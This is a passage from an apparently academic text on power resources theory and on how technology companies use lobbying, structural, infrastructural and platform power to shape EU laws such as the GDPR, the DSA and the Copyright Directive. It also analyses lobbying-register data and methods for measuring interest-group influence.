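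The Swedish case does not fit the 1974 model perfectly. Labour was catching up with capital in the 1930s, so the narrowing gap should have produced more open conflict. Korpi answered that the conflict moved into politics, where workers could press their demands without losing wages. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both a rise and a fall in strikes can count as signs of labour's growing strength. Researchers need to show that the demands reappeared in elections and legislation.

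Prosperity may also have helped keep the peace. Korpi thought steady growth and a shortage of labour were important, because employers could raise pay without major changes in the distribution of income. Stoppages increased again in the 1970s, when growth faltered, although the unions were as large as ever. Nowak (2018), in *The Spectre of Social Democracy*, adds that Korpi ignored postwar Sweden's many wildcat strikes, which were called without the union's approval.

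Evidence from other countries gives Korpi's explanation some support. In his 2006 article, he reported that only Sweden, Norway and Austria went from very high conflict before the war to very low conflict after it, and that these were also the only countries where social democrats established themselves in government for decades. Strikes remained common in Italy, France, the United States and Canada, where socialist parties were absent or excluded from power. Strikes also remained common in Finland, even though Social Democrats took part in government. Korpi attributed this to a labour movement split between Social Democrats and Communists. Three cases are not many, but their timing is easier to explain by changes in government than by general industrial development.

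### Unions, parties and welfare states

The same reasoning extends to social policy. People who are more likely to lose their jobs, fall ill or become poor usually have less money to cope with these problems. They therefore have a common interest in public insurance, while employers and wealthier people tend to prefer markets, where their money gives them an advantage. Power resources theorists therefore expect the welfare state to be more generous and equal where unions and left-wing parties are stronger.

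*The Democratic Class Struggle* (Korpi, 1983) combined a study of Sweden with a comparison of 18 countries in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. John Stephens had made a similar argument in *The Transition from Capitalism to Socialism* (1979), and Gøsta Esping-Andersen followed with *Politics against Markets* (1985). Researchers in this tradition measured labour's resources by union membership and unity, the left's votes and seats, and above all the left's years in government. Many of their studies found that labour's strength helped to explain differences between welfare states, including differences in pensions, health care and family support.

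Esping-Andersen also changed what researchers were trying to explain. Earlier studies had compared social spending as a share of national income, but a government can spend heavily without making people much more equal or secure. In *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990), he measured decommodification, the degree to which people can maintain their standard of living without depending on the market. He calculated it from how generous pensions, sickness benefits and unemployment benefits were, and how easily people could get them. The liberal welfare states of the English-speaking countries scored lowest, the conservative ones came next, and the social democratic ones of the Nordic countries scored highest.

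The conservative chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced Germany's first social insurance programmes in the 1880s, which seems to contradict the theory. Korpi argued that conservative elites were responding to the threat from a growing working class and its new socialist parties, which in most European countries appeared before the first social insurance laws. If so, workers benefited from resources they had barely begun to use. They did not design the programmes, however. Bismarck created separate ones for different occupations, which helped to keep workers divided.

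The theory seems to explain the growth of welfare states better than what happened to them later. Evelyne Huber and John Stephens (2001) concluded from half a century of evidence that labour's resources were decisive after the war but stopped being so from about the 1980s. Korpi, still defending the theory, argued with Joakim Palme in 2003 that steady social spending had concealed cuts. Unemployment had risen, so the same share of national income had to cover more people in need.

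### Did employers want the welfare state?

Peter Swenson, an American political scientist, argued that Korpi had underestimated employers' part in building welfare states. In his account, Swedish employers and unions in the same industries formed alliances, and leading employers tacitly supported the Social Democrats. A related school, known as varieties of capitalism, explains why employers might want social insurance. Workers take a risk when they learn a skill that only one company or industry uses, because the skill is worth little elsewhere. Unemployment insurance reduces this risk, so companies that need such skills should support it.

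In his 2006 reply, Korpi distinguished three kinds of actor. Protagonists start the campaign for a reform and put it on the agenda. Consenters join later and accept it, perhaps because they fear voters or have won changes to it. Antagonists oppose it throughout. He thought employers had sometimes been consenters, and that his critics had mistaken this consent for a desire for reform. He proposed inferring what an actor really wanted from when it entered the process.

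His critics' research supports him on this point. Isabela Mares, who studied France and Germany, concluded that employers "were not 'agenda setters'", apart from their support for disability insurance in Germany in the 1880s. Both small and large French employers had opposed the compulsory insurance that France introduced in 1928. Swenson also found that employers had seldom taken the initiative in Sweden or the United States.

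The Swedish archives are even less favourable to the idea of a tacit alliance. From 1933 to 1953, the heads of the country's five largest multinational companies ran an informal "Directors' Club" that tried to organise opposition to the Social Democratic government. In 1942 about twenty business leaders formed another circle, which secretly moved money from SAF's funds for industrial disputes to the Conservative and Liberal parties. Sigfrid Edström, whom Swenson described as promoting consensus between the classes, belonged to both groups.

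Researchers can mistake consent for enthusiasm, as the debate over Sweden's 1946 pension reform shows. Swenson saw employers' support for generous pensions as evidence that they could be keener reformers than the Social Democrats. Korpi pointed out that the Conservatives had long resisted costly reforms and changed course only after their share of the vote almost halved between 1930 and 1944. In technology law, a company that welcomes a bill once it is certain to pass may likewise be a consenter. A researcher who compared the final law only with the company's latest statement would wrongly count the company as a winner.

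But the order in which people act does not always show who has power. Korpi accepted that protagonists consider how others will react. A reformer may propose only what employers are likely to tolerate, just as Mayor Lee's critics thought he proposed only what New Haven's businessmen would accept. The employers would then look like consenters even though they had shaped the proposal from the start. To rule this out, researchers would need evidence of what the reformers wanted before they compromised, such as internal drafts.

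### Gender and institutions

Feminist scholars objected that the theory assumed everyone had the working life of a man. Decommodification measures how well people can live without selling their labour, but many women had no paid job, and benefits tied to employment could leave them dependent on their husbands. Because getting a paid job could be a form of independence for these women, Ann Orloff proposed also measuring access to paid work and the ability to support one's own household. Campillo and Sola report that the theory's main defenders largely accepted the criticism. Esping-Andersen began measuring how far policies reduce people's reliance on their families, and Korpi studied gender equality alongside class.

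This also changed the theory's account of who has resources. Several studies found that childcare and support for families depended largely on women's movements and their alliances with left-wing parties. The revised theory is easier to apply to privacy, where the people affected do not form a class, but it is less specific. In the original version, researchers used people's position in the labour market to decide whose resources to count, while a researcher who studies privacy has to justify the choice of groups.

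Other critics argued that Korpi had neglected institutions. Theda Skocpol thought that officials, existing policies and electoral systems affected outcomes independently of class conflict. Paul Pierson and others added that a welfare programme creates its own defenders, because the people who receive its benefits or work for it will resist cuts even if unions decline.

Korpi saw institutions mainly as the results of earlier conflicts. In 1985 he argued that fighting uses up resources, as does keeping them "liquid", or ready for use. Institutions reduce both demands because the stronger side can benefit from their routine operation without continually exerting power. Refslund and Arnholtz object that an institution can outlast the balance of power that produced it and become a resource itself. They are correct. In technology law, for example, campaigners can still use a right to complain about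 the misuse of personal data long after its supporters have lost their majority in parliament.

### Having resources and using them

The most general objection is that having a resource is different from using it well. In *Power Analysis and World Politics*, David Baldwin discussed how often predictions based on countries' resources fail, and called this the "paradox of unrealized power". One common explanation is that the stronger country lacked the skill or will to use its resources. Baldwin preferred the explanation that people had counted resources without asking what they were good for. Nuclear weapons may deter an invasion but be useless in a trade negotiation. Similarly, a company's lobbying budget may help with technical amendments but do nothing to win a referendum.

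This weakens any ranking of groups by their total resources, but it is less of a problem for Korpi's model, in which the parties compare resources for a particular conflict. Korpi also distinguished acquiring resources from mobilising them. In practice, researchers have often relied on simple measures such as union membership. Refslund and Arnholtz criticise this because membership figures do not show whether members are willing to act.

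Nowak attacks the assumption that weak groups stay quiet. Movements against apartheid in South Africa and for democracy in Brazil peaked in the 1980s, although their members faced violent governments and poor odds. Nowak attributes many such struggles to dignity and a sense of customary rights. Korpi's formula can allow for this, since someone who cares enough about a goal may act despite a small chance of success. But if researchers infer how much people care from the fact that they fought, the formula can explain any outcome. They need separate evidence, such as surveys or statements from before the conflict.

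Nowak also argues that actors' goals cannot be inferred from their resources. German airline pilots, for example, went on strike more than twelve times in 2014 and 2015, using their ability to stop air transport to protect their early retirement and to resist outsourcing to low-wage subsidiaries. Counting their resources would help explain why they could strike effectively, but not why they organised separately from the much lower-paid cabin crew. Researchers studying technology companies likewise have to find out what each company wants, because two equally rich companies may support opposite rules.

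### Rival predictions for technology law

Neither Dahl nor Korpi developed his theory to explain technology law, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments. Some researchers have already extended the idea of power resources to this field. For example, Kemmerling (2024) studies "digital power resources", such as data and platforms, in *Business Power in Digital Capitalism*.

Pluralism and power resources theory are hardest to tell apart when a law attracts wide attention, because under both, large numbers of voters can defeat a rich industry. Their predictions differ more for obscure rules. Pluralists would expect the winners to vary with the issue, since different groups are active in different fields. Power resources theorists would expect companies to win most of the time, often without a dispute, because the public's main resources are hard to organise and companies'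 resources are ready to use.

| | Pluralism | Power resources theory |
|---|---|---|
| Who mobilises? | Any group that feels threatened, including people who are normally inactive | Groups that have enough resources to expect some success; weaker groups often stay quiet even when they object |
| Who wins when attention is low? | Whichever groups are active on that issue, so the winners vary | Usually companies, across many issues and often unopposed |
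| What happens when resources shift? | Other groups respond with different resources, so no group dominates for long | If the gap narrows, open conflict increases and the law moves towards the side that has gained; if it widens, disputes become rarer and the law favours the stronger side |

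## What technology firms hold that other groups do not

A privacy group with enough money could match a technology company's lobbyists, lawyers and researchers, but it could not acquire a cloud service or a billion users. If cloud services and users also bring political influence, pluralists will find it hard to treat a technology company as one interest group among many. Charles Lindblom had earlier made a similar argument about business in general.

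In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Lindblom observed that governments in market economies leave most decisions about investment, jobs and production to private companies. Officials can forbid a company to do something, but they cannot order it to build a factory or hire more people. They have to offer it incentives, such as low taxes or favourable rules. If enough companies invest less, unemployment rises and voters blame the government. Officials therefore look after companies' needs even when nobody lobbies them. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business.

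In 1982 Charles Lindblom described a "punishing recoil mechanism". When companies dislike a reform, they invest less, and the economy suffers even if no company meant to punish the government. Unlike workers on strike, companies do not need to act together to have this effect, so Olson's free-rider problem does not hold them back.

### When business loses

The political scientist David Vogel objected that business often loses. In *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989), he described how American companies lost a series of disputes over pollution, consumer protection and workplace safety between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, then regained much of their influence. Governments needed private investment throughout, so this need alone cannot explain the change. Vogel thought political scientists should study business as an interest group whose influence rises and falls.

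Later researchers replied that governments' dependence on business, which gives business what they call structural power, also rises and falls. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in 2002 that this power was strong in the United States before the 1930s, when the states made most social policy and feared that companies would move to a neighbouring state. During the Depression the federal government took over much of this policy. Companies could not leave the country as easily as they could leave a state, and Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935.

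Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke (2014) compared the American and British bank rescues of 2008. The largest American banks depended on the American market for their future income, so the US government got them to accept public capital, including those that did not want it. The British government wanted a similar plan for its whole industry, but HSBC earned most of its revenue abroad and could refuse.

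The same reasoning applies to a platform that threatens to leave. Suppose a privacy rule would cost the platform €300 million a year (all figures here are invented). In a small country where it earns €200 million a year, it would save money by leaving, so the threat is credible. In the EU, where it earns €10 billion a year, leaving would cost it €9.7 billion a year more than complying. The EU can therefore be firmer than a small country. The platform can still make smaller threats, such as building its next data centre elsewhere or delaying a new product.

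### Three kinds of power in one company

Amazon's lobbying is an example of instrumental power, which companies exercise through deliberate political activity. Its structural power comes from the jobs and investment it provides. In 2018–2020 it had 1,179 times as many employees as the median large American company, according to Kemmerling, and American cities competed to host its new headquarters. Amazon also has infrastructural power, which comes from owning facilities that others rely on. Independent sellers need its marketplace to reach customers, and many companies run their software on its cloud service, Amazon Web Services.

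The owner of such a facility can shut others out, change the terms on which they use it, and watch what they do there. Gorwa and colleagues mention allegations that Amazon pushed independent sellers down its rankings and copied their most popular products.

If Amazon closed its lobbying offices, it would lose much of its instrumental power but keep its warehouses, employees and cloud customers. A firm can also have infrastructural power with little structural power. A cloud company might employ almost nobody in a country but run the computer systems in that country's hospitals, so its departure would disrupt the hospitals while barely affecting employment.

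### Digital power resources

In *Digital Power Resources (DPR)*, Kemmerling and Trampusch (2023) extended Korpi's concept to data and digital technology. They define digital power resources as means, rooted in data and digital technologies and infrastructures, that let their holders reward or punish others. The structural resources are data and the technologies for analysing it. A company with plentiful, varied and up-to-date data can improve its products faster than its rivals and can refuse them access to the data. The infrastructural resources are the platforms, cloud services, networks and technical standards that other companies need.

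The study covered the six largest independent companies by turnover in each of five industries in each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and France), or 120 companies in total. The industries were digital companies, internet providers, hardware makers and IT consultancies, vehicle makers, and machinery makers. For structural resources, the study added intangible assets and research spending to the usual measures of employees, sales and total assets, and compared each company with the median large company in its country. For infrastructural resources, it recorded which companies helped set standards for the industrial internet, which connects machines and vehicles, and which companies ran a platform or an industrial cloud.

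The results, which also appear in Kemmerling's thesis, differ by country:

| | Structural resources | Infrastructural resources |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Digital and hardware companies lead, even on employees and sales; carmakers are losing ground | Most active in setting standards; dominant in advertising, e-commerce and cloud services |
| Germany | Carmakers, Siemens and Bosch lead; SAP is the main digital exception | Manufacturers help to set standards and run platforms for connected cars and machines |
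| France | Large manufacturers lead; Dassault Systèmes and IT consultancies are also strong | Manufacturers run platforms, but fewer companies help to set standards |
| United Kingdom | No clear pattern, apart from strong internet providers such as Vodafone | Little part in setting standards; some sizeable e-commerce platforms |

German carmakers used one of these resources, data, in their dealings with cloud companies. They feared that Google, Apple and Amazon would take control of the data from their cars, so they built their own private clouds. But from 2018, Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler began working with Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Kemmerling and Trampusch explain that the carmakers could set conditions because the cloud companies needed their data to develop industrial software. Volkswagen decides who may see the data in its industrial cloud, and Microsoft guaranteed that it would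 store companies' data in Europe. The carmakers' control of data from connected cars also led to a new disagreement with small repair businesses over data-sharing rules.

These indicators are rough. Intangible assets include brands, patents and staff training as well as data, and the researchers counted each company only in the country of its headquarters. The German results therefore leave out Amazon and Microsoft, although most manufacturers in the sample rented computing capacity from American companies. Volkswagen succeeded in a commercial negotiation, which does not show that owning data helps a company change a law. But the findings do support the pluralist view that business is divided. A German carmaker and an American cloud company may want different rules even though both have digital power resources.

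### Users as allies

In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2020) argue that the largest platforms have "platform power", meaning the tacit support of consumers who use them every day and would resent any politician who made them less convenient. Consumers both depend on Amazon and love it, whereas they only depended on US Steel and only love Lego. This support helps explain why politicians hesitated for years to regulate Google and Facebook, beyond what lobbying and the firms' relatively small workforces explain.

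As evidence, Culpepper and Thelen cite a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 56 per cent of American adults wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, while only 39 per cent wanted the government to do so. But Americans are especially wary of government policing speech, so the survey does not show that users would oppose a privacy law. Culpepper and Thelen also accept that consumers have little reason to oppose a rule that leaves the service as convenient as before.

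They expect the alliance between users and platforms to break down when their interests conflict on an issue, or when events lead people to think as citizens instead of consumers. In 2013 the GDPR was already before the European Parliament and had attracted heavy lobbying but little public attention. Edward Snowden then revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting data through companies such as Google and Facebook. Public interest in the GDPR jumped, and the outrage contributed to a stricter law.

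The public learned in 2018 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. California passed a privacy law a few months later, within a week of drafting it, although legislators were also hurrying to head off a ballot initiative on the same subject.

A pluralist could accept most of this argument. Politicians who fear angry users are anticipating voters' reactions, as Dahl thought politicians did. But a platform can mobilise those voters unusually cheaply. A campaign group has to find and persuade millions of people who each have little at stake, while a platform can put a message on all their screens at almost no cost. Google did this in Australia in 2020 to oppose a plan to make it pay for news, according to Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*. Parliament still passed the law in 2021.

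### Mobilising users over copyright

Two fights over copyright show how much the results of such campaigns can differ. In 2012, American legislators abandoned two bipartisan bills against online piracy after large and small websites blacked out their pages in protest. A similar campaign failed to stop the EU's Copyright Directive of 2019, which requires platforms to prevent their users from infringing copyright and gives press publishers rights over the use of their articles online.

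The European campaign began in June 2018. YouTube's chief executive urged its video creators to speak out, several editions of Wikipedia blacked out their pages or displayed protest banners, and more than five million people signed a petition. Parliament sent the text back for amendment in July but approved a new version in September. Reddit, Twitch and other sites ran protest banners five days before the final vote in March 2019, and up to 100,000 people demonstrated in Germany, but the directive passed.

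Kemmerling, in *Saving the internet?*, analysed three million tweets and 1,010 newspaper articles to find out why. He counted words associated with 12 ways of presenting the directive, such as censorship or fair pay for artists, and tracked how they changed after each protest. The protests increased attention everywhere, but they changed the debate in some countries much more than in others. He then compared Germany, where the campaign did well, with France, where it failed:

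| | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper coverage of technology scandals in 2019 | 33% of its 2013 level | About the same as in 2013 |
| People who thought platforms' existing measures against illegal content were ineffective (June 2018) | 38% | 56% |
| Average number of people employed by a cultural business (2019) | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| MEPs' votes on the directive | Mostly against, except for the Christian Democrats | More than 80% in favour |

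French readers could easily believe that the directive would protect artists from powerful platforms, because they were used to criticism of technology companies and most French cultural businesses were small. In Germany, where publishers were much larger, opponents could more easily present the directive as censorship for the benefit of big business. After the March protests, German MEPs' tweets became more hostile to the directive, while French MEPs' tweets became more favourable. The same campaign therefore seems to have helped the platforms in Germany and hurt them in France.

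Because the two countries differed in all these ways, the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. France also has a strong legal tradition of authors' rights, which may have influenced its MEPs regardless of newspaper coverage. Wikipedia, a non-profit project, and digital rights groups took part in the campaign, so it was not purely corporate. The biggest platforms also had less reason to fight than in 2012. YouTube already had software for detecting copyrighted material, while smaller rivals would have had to buy or build it.

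Kemmerling adds that a campaign in the EU has to win over as many as 28 national publics, each with its own media and arguments. It also has to influence governments. The German government voted for the directive in the Council despite the demonstrations, reportedly in return for French support for the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline.

User support can fail in the United States too. In March 2023, influencers demonstrated outside the Capitol in support of TikTok, but in 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or see it banned. This fits Culpepper and Thelen's argument, since legislators treated TikTok mainly as a threat to national security, which concerns people as citizens.

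### Lobbying over the Digital Services Act

Gorwa and colleagues looked for five strategies: seeking access to policymakers, building coalitions, mobilising users or dependent businesses, public relations, and funding research and other organisations. They found no sign that Google, Meta, Amazon or the other large platforms had sent their European users notifications or shown them banners against the DSA. If users are such a valuable resource, the companies might have been expected to mobilise them.

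The companies relied on older methods. In meetings with officials, they concentrated on the costliest proposals, such as limits on tracking-based advertising. They also worked through groups representing small businesses. Facebook spent almost €7 million on newspaper advertisements in Germany in the first nine months of 2021, about €2.5 million of it on the message that small businesses relied on its pages. Google funded a study that predicted the DSA could cost the European economy €85 billion, before the Commission had published a draft. Smaller technology companies that depended on app stores, including Spotify and Epic Games, also lobbied, forming a coalition with European publishers to demand stricter rules for the companies that ran the stores.

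Gorwa and colleagues suggest several reasons why the platforms did not mobilize their users. Europeans may care more about privacy than Americans and trust the platforms less. Commission officials do not face elections, so angry users threaten them less. Small European businesses may have looked like better allies when the EU wanted more technology companies of its own. The researchers did not measure whether any of the five strategies changed the law.

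Ylönen and Nordström (2025) report the views of some of the people the companies lobbied. Their *Digijätit Euroopan unionissa* ("Digital giants in the European Union") draws on 21 interviews with MEPs, their assistants, political advisers and officials, most of whom played central roles in the DSA and DMA negotiations. They identify three features of the companies' lobbying: hiding behind apparently independent groups, building authority as technical experts, and using their control of the platforms.

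A Commission official recalled a letter to the Commission's president in which associations of small businesses said they had no problems with platforms. An intern looked into 35 of the associations and found that 34 had funding from at least one of Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. The associations may still have been sincere, because many small businesses do depend on the platforms. A parliamentary assistant thought some organisations were too afraid of Google and Facebook to speak against them, since a business that disappeared from their services could lose most of its marketing. Infrastructural power would explain this silence, which Korpi's theory would also predict.

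Interviewees disagreed about how well the lobbying had worked. One assistant said that a text from Google had in effect killed a proposal on digital advertising in the Council. Others thought people exaggerated the companies' influence, and described several limits on it:

- The companies were foreign, so they lacked the natural support that national governments give their own industries.
- The EU increasingly wanted "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology.
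- The Cambridge Analytica scandal had damaged trust in the companies, and according to one adviser, Social Democratic MEPs no longer met the five largest individually.
- Opponents lobbied too. One Commission official claimed to have met more lobbyists who were against the big technology companies than for them.

These accounts are first-hand, but politicians and officials have reasons to play down how much lobbyists influenced them. They may also miss influence that came through a think tank or a small business association.

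Kausche and Weiss argue in *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance* that the platforms prevailed because the DSA made their position as gatekeepers of the internet legitimate and permanent. They say the companies achieved this by quietly shaping the options that policymakers considered, helped by services that seemed indispensable. The disagreement is partly about the baseline. The companies did badly compared with having no new law, but they may have done well compared with a law that broke up their services or banned advertising based on tracking. Settling the disagreement would require evidence that policymakers would have seriously considered such a law if the companies had been weaker.

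### Computing power, models and cloud services

AI adds computing power and the models themselves to the resources companies control. Kemmerling and Trampusch considered counting companies that sell pay-per-use access to general-purpose AI, but they could not get enough data. Their figures on cloud services date from 2020 and 2021, before most businesses and governments had begun using large language models.

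The political value of these resources depends on how easily customers could do without them. A government that loses access to computing power may have to wait years for a new data centre. Moving hospital records to another cloud is quicker but still costly and risky. Customers' dependence on a model's developer varies more. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough computing power can run it and the developer cannot take it back. Control of data centres may therefore be a more lasting source of power than control of any one model.

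Customers can also reduce their dependence by using several suppliers. Siemens, Bosch and Continental already do this with their industrial platforms, according to Kemmerling. A government that did the same could regulate any one supplier with less fear of the consequences.

Ylönen and Nordström argue that control of digital infrastructure affects the conditions under which everyone in politics works. Politicians need social media to reach voters, and EU institutions depend on Microsoft's software. In January 2025 Elon Musk gave Alice Weidel, a leader of the far-right party Alternative for Germany, a large audience on his platform X before the German election. The same month, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called on President Trump to resist European regulation. Support from the US government may make up for American companies' lack of allies among European governments. But Musk's and Zuckerberg's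 actions could also backfire, since they give Europeans more reason to want independence from American technology.

It is easier to show that governments depend on these companies than to show that this dependence has changed a law. Better evidence of its effect on laws would come from internal documents in which officials drop or weaken a proposal because they fear losing a service. Researchers could also compare governments that rely on one cloud company with similar governments that use several, to see whether the first group regulates cloud companies less strictly.

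Users might also turn their numbers into a resource. Monteiro (2026) proposes building collective user power to counterbalance the platforms through "platform federalism," a scheme that draws on how constitutions divide power. Like Korpi's workers, users have little power unless they act together. But factory workers can at least find one another, while users often have to rely on the platform itself to reach other users.

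## Measuring lobbying resources and measuring influence

Resources such as a cloud service or a billion users are hard to quantify, and nobody has a good way to do it, but researchers can count lobbying budgets and staff. Ruohonen did this for privacy lobbying in the EU. His data date from 2019, before the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act, but they still show how much the results depend on what a researcher counts.

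### Privacy lobbyists in 2019

Ruohonen searched a June 2019 copy of the EU Transparency Register for registrants whose stated goals and activities mentioned "data protection", "gdpr" or "privacy", and used machine translation to repeat the search in all the EU's official languages. After dropping five religious organisations and 27 registrants he could not classify, he had 1,040 registrants in six groups: 616 companies and business associations, 166 NGOs, 115 law firms and consultants, 70 unions and professional associations, 44 research institutions and 29 public authorities.

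A keyword search finds everyone who mentions privacy, including those who do not campaign for it. The ten NGOs with the largest budgets included BEUC, the European consumer organisation, the European Patients' Forum, and the NHS Confederation, which represents health service organisations in Britain. EDRi was not among the ten. Health groups may want easier access to patient data for research, which EDRi's wording in the GDPR draft would have restricted, so the 166 NGOs were not all on the same side.

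Ruohonen compared four resources. For money, he used each registrant's declared yearly lobbying budget, taking the top figure if the registrant gave a range. For staff, he counted the people involved in lobbying, whether full-time or not. He also recorded where each registrant had its home office and which other registered organisations it belonged to.

Businesses and NGOs had similar median budgets, although those of NGOs and unions were slightly smaller. Median staff numbers did not differ significantly between the groups. When Ruohonen compared mean budgets instead, companies and business associations formed one cluster, while NGOs fell into another with unions, law firms and consultants.

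The totals were much further apart. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Apple and Amazon together declared €19.5 million, slightly less than all 166 NGOs combined, and adding IBM's €2 million put the companies ahead. The NGOs' total was therefore around €20 million, an average of roughly €120,000 each, while the 25 largest business budgets came to €72.7 million.

Businesses also had more ties to other organisations. The European Banking Federation had 41, while EDRi, the best-connected NGO, had 15. About 31 per cent of businesses' ties were to other businesses in the sample and only about 1 per cent, or 13 ties, were to NGOs. The smaller number of NGOs does not fully explain this gap, since they made up 16 per cent of the sample but only about 3 per cent of businesses' ties within it. The 13 ties between businesses and NGOs made up 8 per cent of the NGOs' total, because NGOs had far fewer ties.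 The count covers only formal memberships, so it leaves out informal alliances over a particular law.

Location was the only resource that seemed to favour NGOs, because most of them were European. Ruohonen recorded 14 per cent of the businesses as having their home office in the United States, but the true share was higher because the method placed Facebook in Ireland.

Ruohonen concludes that a few technology giants have more resources than all the NGOs combined. His figures support this for money, if IBM counts as one of the giants, but not for staff. The five giants declared 67 people, or 76 with IBM, while the ten NGOs with the largest budgets declared 94. Budgets are also a poor guide to who cared most about privacy, because they cover all of a registrant's EU lobbying. Eight of the 25 largest budgets belonged to banks, insurers or their associations. The main European branch of the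 Interactive Advertising Bureau, whose industry was at the centre of disputes over the GDPR, declared only about €399,000 and five lobbyists.

### Averages and totals

The same data can make two sides look equal or very unequal. Suppose four NGOs have budgets of €50,000, €100,000, €100,000 and €150,000, while eleven businesses have €100,000 each and a twelfth has €4.9 million.

| | NGOs | Businesses | Businesses' advantage |
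|---|---|---|---|
| Median | €100,000 | €100,000 | None |
| Mean | €100,000 | €500,000 | 5 times |
| Total | €400,000 | €6 million | 15 times |

One very large budget barely affects the median. It raises the mean, but the mean doesn't reflect how many organisations are on each side. If the average business budget is five times the average NGO budget and there are three times as many businesses, businesses have 15 times as much money in total. In Ruohonen's sample there were 3.7 businesses for every NGO, so businesses would have had 3.7 times as much money even if the average budgets had been equal.

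The median is the right measure of whether an ordinary group can afford to take part, which matters to pluralists. The total is a better measure of how much one side can bring to a dispute, but only if its members want the same thing. Suppose six of the smaller businesses in the example support the NGOs. The NGOs' side then has €1 million and the remaining businesses have €5.4 million, so the business advantage falls from 15 times to about five. If the giant alone changes sides, the NGOs' side has €5.3 million and the other businesses have €1.1 million. Businesses do disagree in practice, as when Spotify and Epic Games lobbied for stricter rules on app stores. A researcher therefore needs to know each organisation's position on a law before adding up any budgets.

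Even an accurate spending total is a good measure of influence only if every euro is equally useful. The tenth position paper making the same argument probably changes fewer minds than the first, so a group that spends 15 times as much as another may have far less than 15 times the influence.

### What technology companies declare now

The five companies' declared spending has roughly doubled since 2019. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals, puts it at more than €35 million for 2025. The newer figures in the table, except Google's, come from the register as it stood in May 2026, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). Google's figure comes from a Financial Times analysis reported in Kitson's *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (2026).

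| | 2019 (€ million) | 2026 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (Facebook) | 3.7 | 10 or more |
| Amazon | 2.0 | 9 |
| Apple | 2.3 | 8 |
| Microsoft | 5.3 | 7 |
| Google | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Total | 19.5 | 38.5 or more |

LobbyControl used the bottom of each range and Ruohonen used the top, so the actual increase is probably larger than it looks, although inflation accounts for part of it.

Google now declares the least lobbying spending of the five companies, yet it has had the most meetings. Andersen (2026) reports in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* ("Big Tech spends millions on influencing the EU") that Google and its subsidiaries had 302 meetings with members and officials of the Parliament and the Commission after the 2024 European election, compared with 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon. Declared spending is therefore an uncertain guide even to how much a company lobbies.

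Lobbying spending across the whole digital industry rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. The number of full-time-equivalent lobbyists rose from 699 to 890 between 2023 and 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. Spending per lobbyist rose only from €162,000 to €170,000 over those two years, so the industry mostly added people. Both articles draw on a study by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaign against corporate lobbying.

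Technology's lead over other industries depends on which spenders are counted. The same study found that the ten largest digital spenders spent three times as much as the ten largest in finance. But when LobbyControl counted every company and association that declared at least €1 million in 2026, the totals were €73 million for technology and €66.75 million for finance. This is probably because technology spending is concentrated in a few very large companies, while finance has more mid-sized spenders.

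Access is also unequal. Kitson reports a count of 5.5 Commission meetings per registered American company and 2.4 per registered European company from the start of 2025 to September 2026. OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic were already among the American companies with the most meetings. NGOs' share of meetings with commissioners' personal staff fell from 22 per cent in the previous Commission to 16 per cent in the current one, while companies and business associations had 69 per cent in 2025. Kitson opens the article by stating that American companies have more influence than European ones, but meetings and budgets measure only resources and their use.

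### Errors and gaps in the register

Researchers cannot use current data to repeat Ruohonen's budget comparison. Since September 2021, organisations that describe themselves as non-commercial have declared their whole budget and main funders instead of their lobbying budget. An NGO's figure may now include research, education and help for individuals, so comparing it with a company's lobbying budget would make the NGO appear to spend far more on lobbying than it does.

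Registrants also choose their own category, which determines what they have to disclose. The European Court of Auditors, which examined the register's operation from 2019 to 2022, warned that groups with outside funding could avoid naming the source by saying they represented only their own or their members' interests. The auditors also found duplicate entries and missing financial data. The secretariat had the equivalent of ten full-time staff to check more than 12,000 registrants. It removed an average of 990 a year, mostly for failed quality checks or late updates, and only six of the removals followed a complaint and an investigation. It cannot impose fines, while Germany can fine a lobbyist up to €50,000 for intentionally breaking its register's rules.

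Campaigners mainly suspect companies of declaring too little. LobbyControl found that the food company Danone declared less than €100,000 for a Brussels office, two and a half lobbyists and membership in several trade associations. The European Biogas Association also declared less than €100,000, but separately reported paying €156,000 to outside lobbyists.

The corrections made so far, however, have mostly lowered the reported amounts. After LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory complained about suspicious entries in 2025, registrants and the secretariat changed entries worth €47.7 million. Increases made up only €2.45 million of this, and the rest came from lower figures and deleted entries. Most known lobbyists with budgets above €1 million have a visible presence in Brussels, whereas many of the exaggerated entries seem to come from obscure organisations that may have filled in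 the form wrongly. Totals for the whole register are therefore less reliable than figures for a few well-known companies, which journalists and rivals can check against offices, staff and meetings.

### Three ways of measuring influence

Even a perfect lobbying register would not show what effect the spending had. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, compares three methods of measuring influence and argues that each misses something different.

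In process tracing, a researcher reconstructs a decision step by step from documents and interviews. Maria Green Cowles used it to argue that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of company heads, helped bring about the Single European Act of the 1980s. The group had access to the main decision-makers, its ideas appeared in their decisions, and the timing fitted. But a gap in the evidence can look like a lack of influence, especially when lobbying takes place in private. Interviewees may also exaggerate or play down lobbyists' influence.

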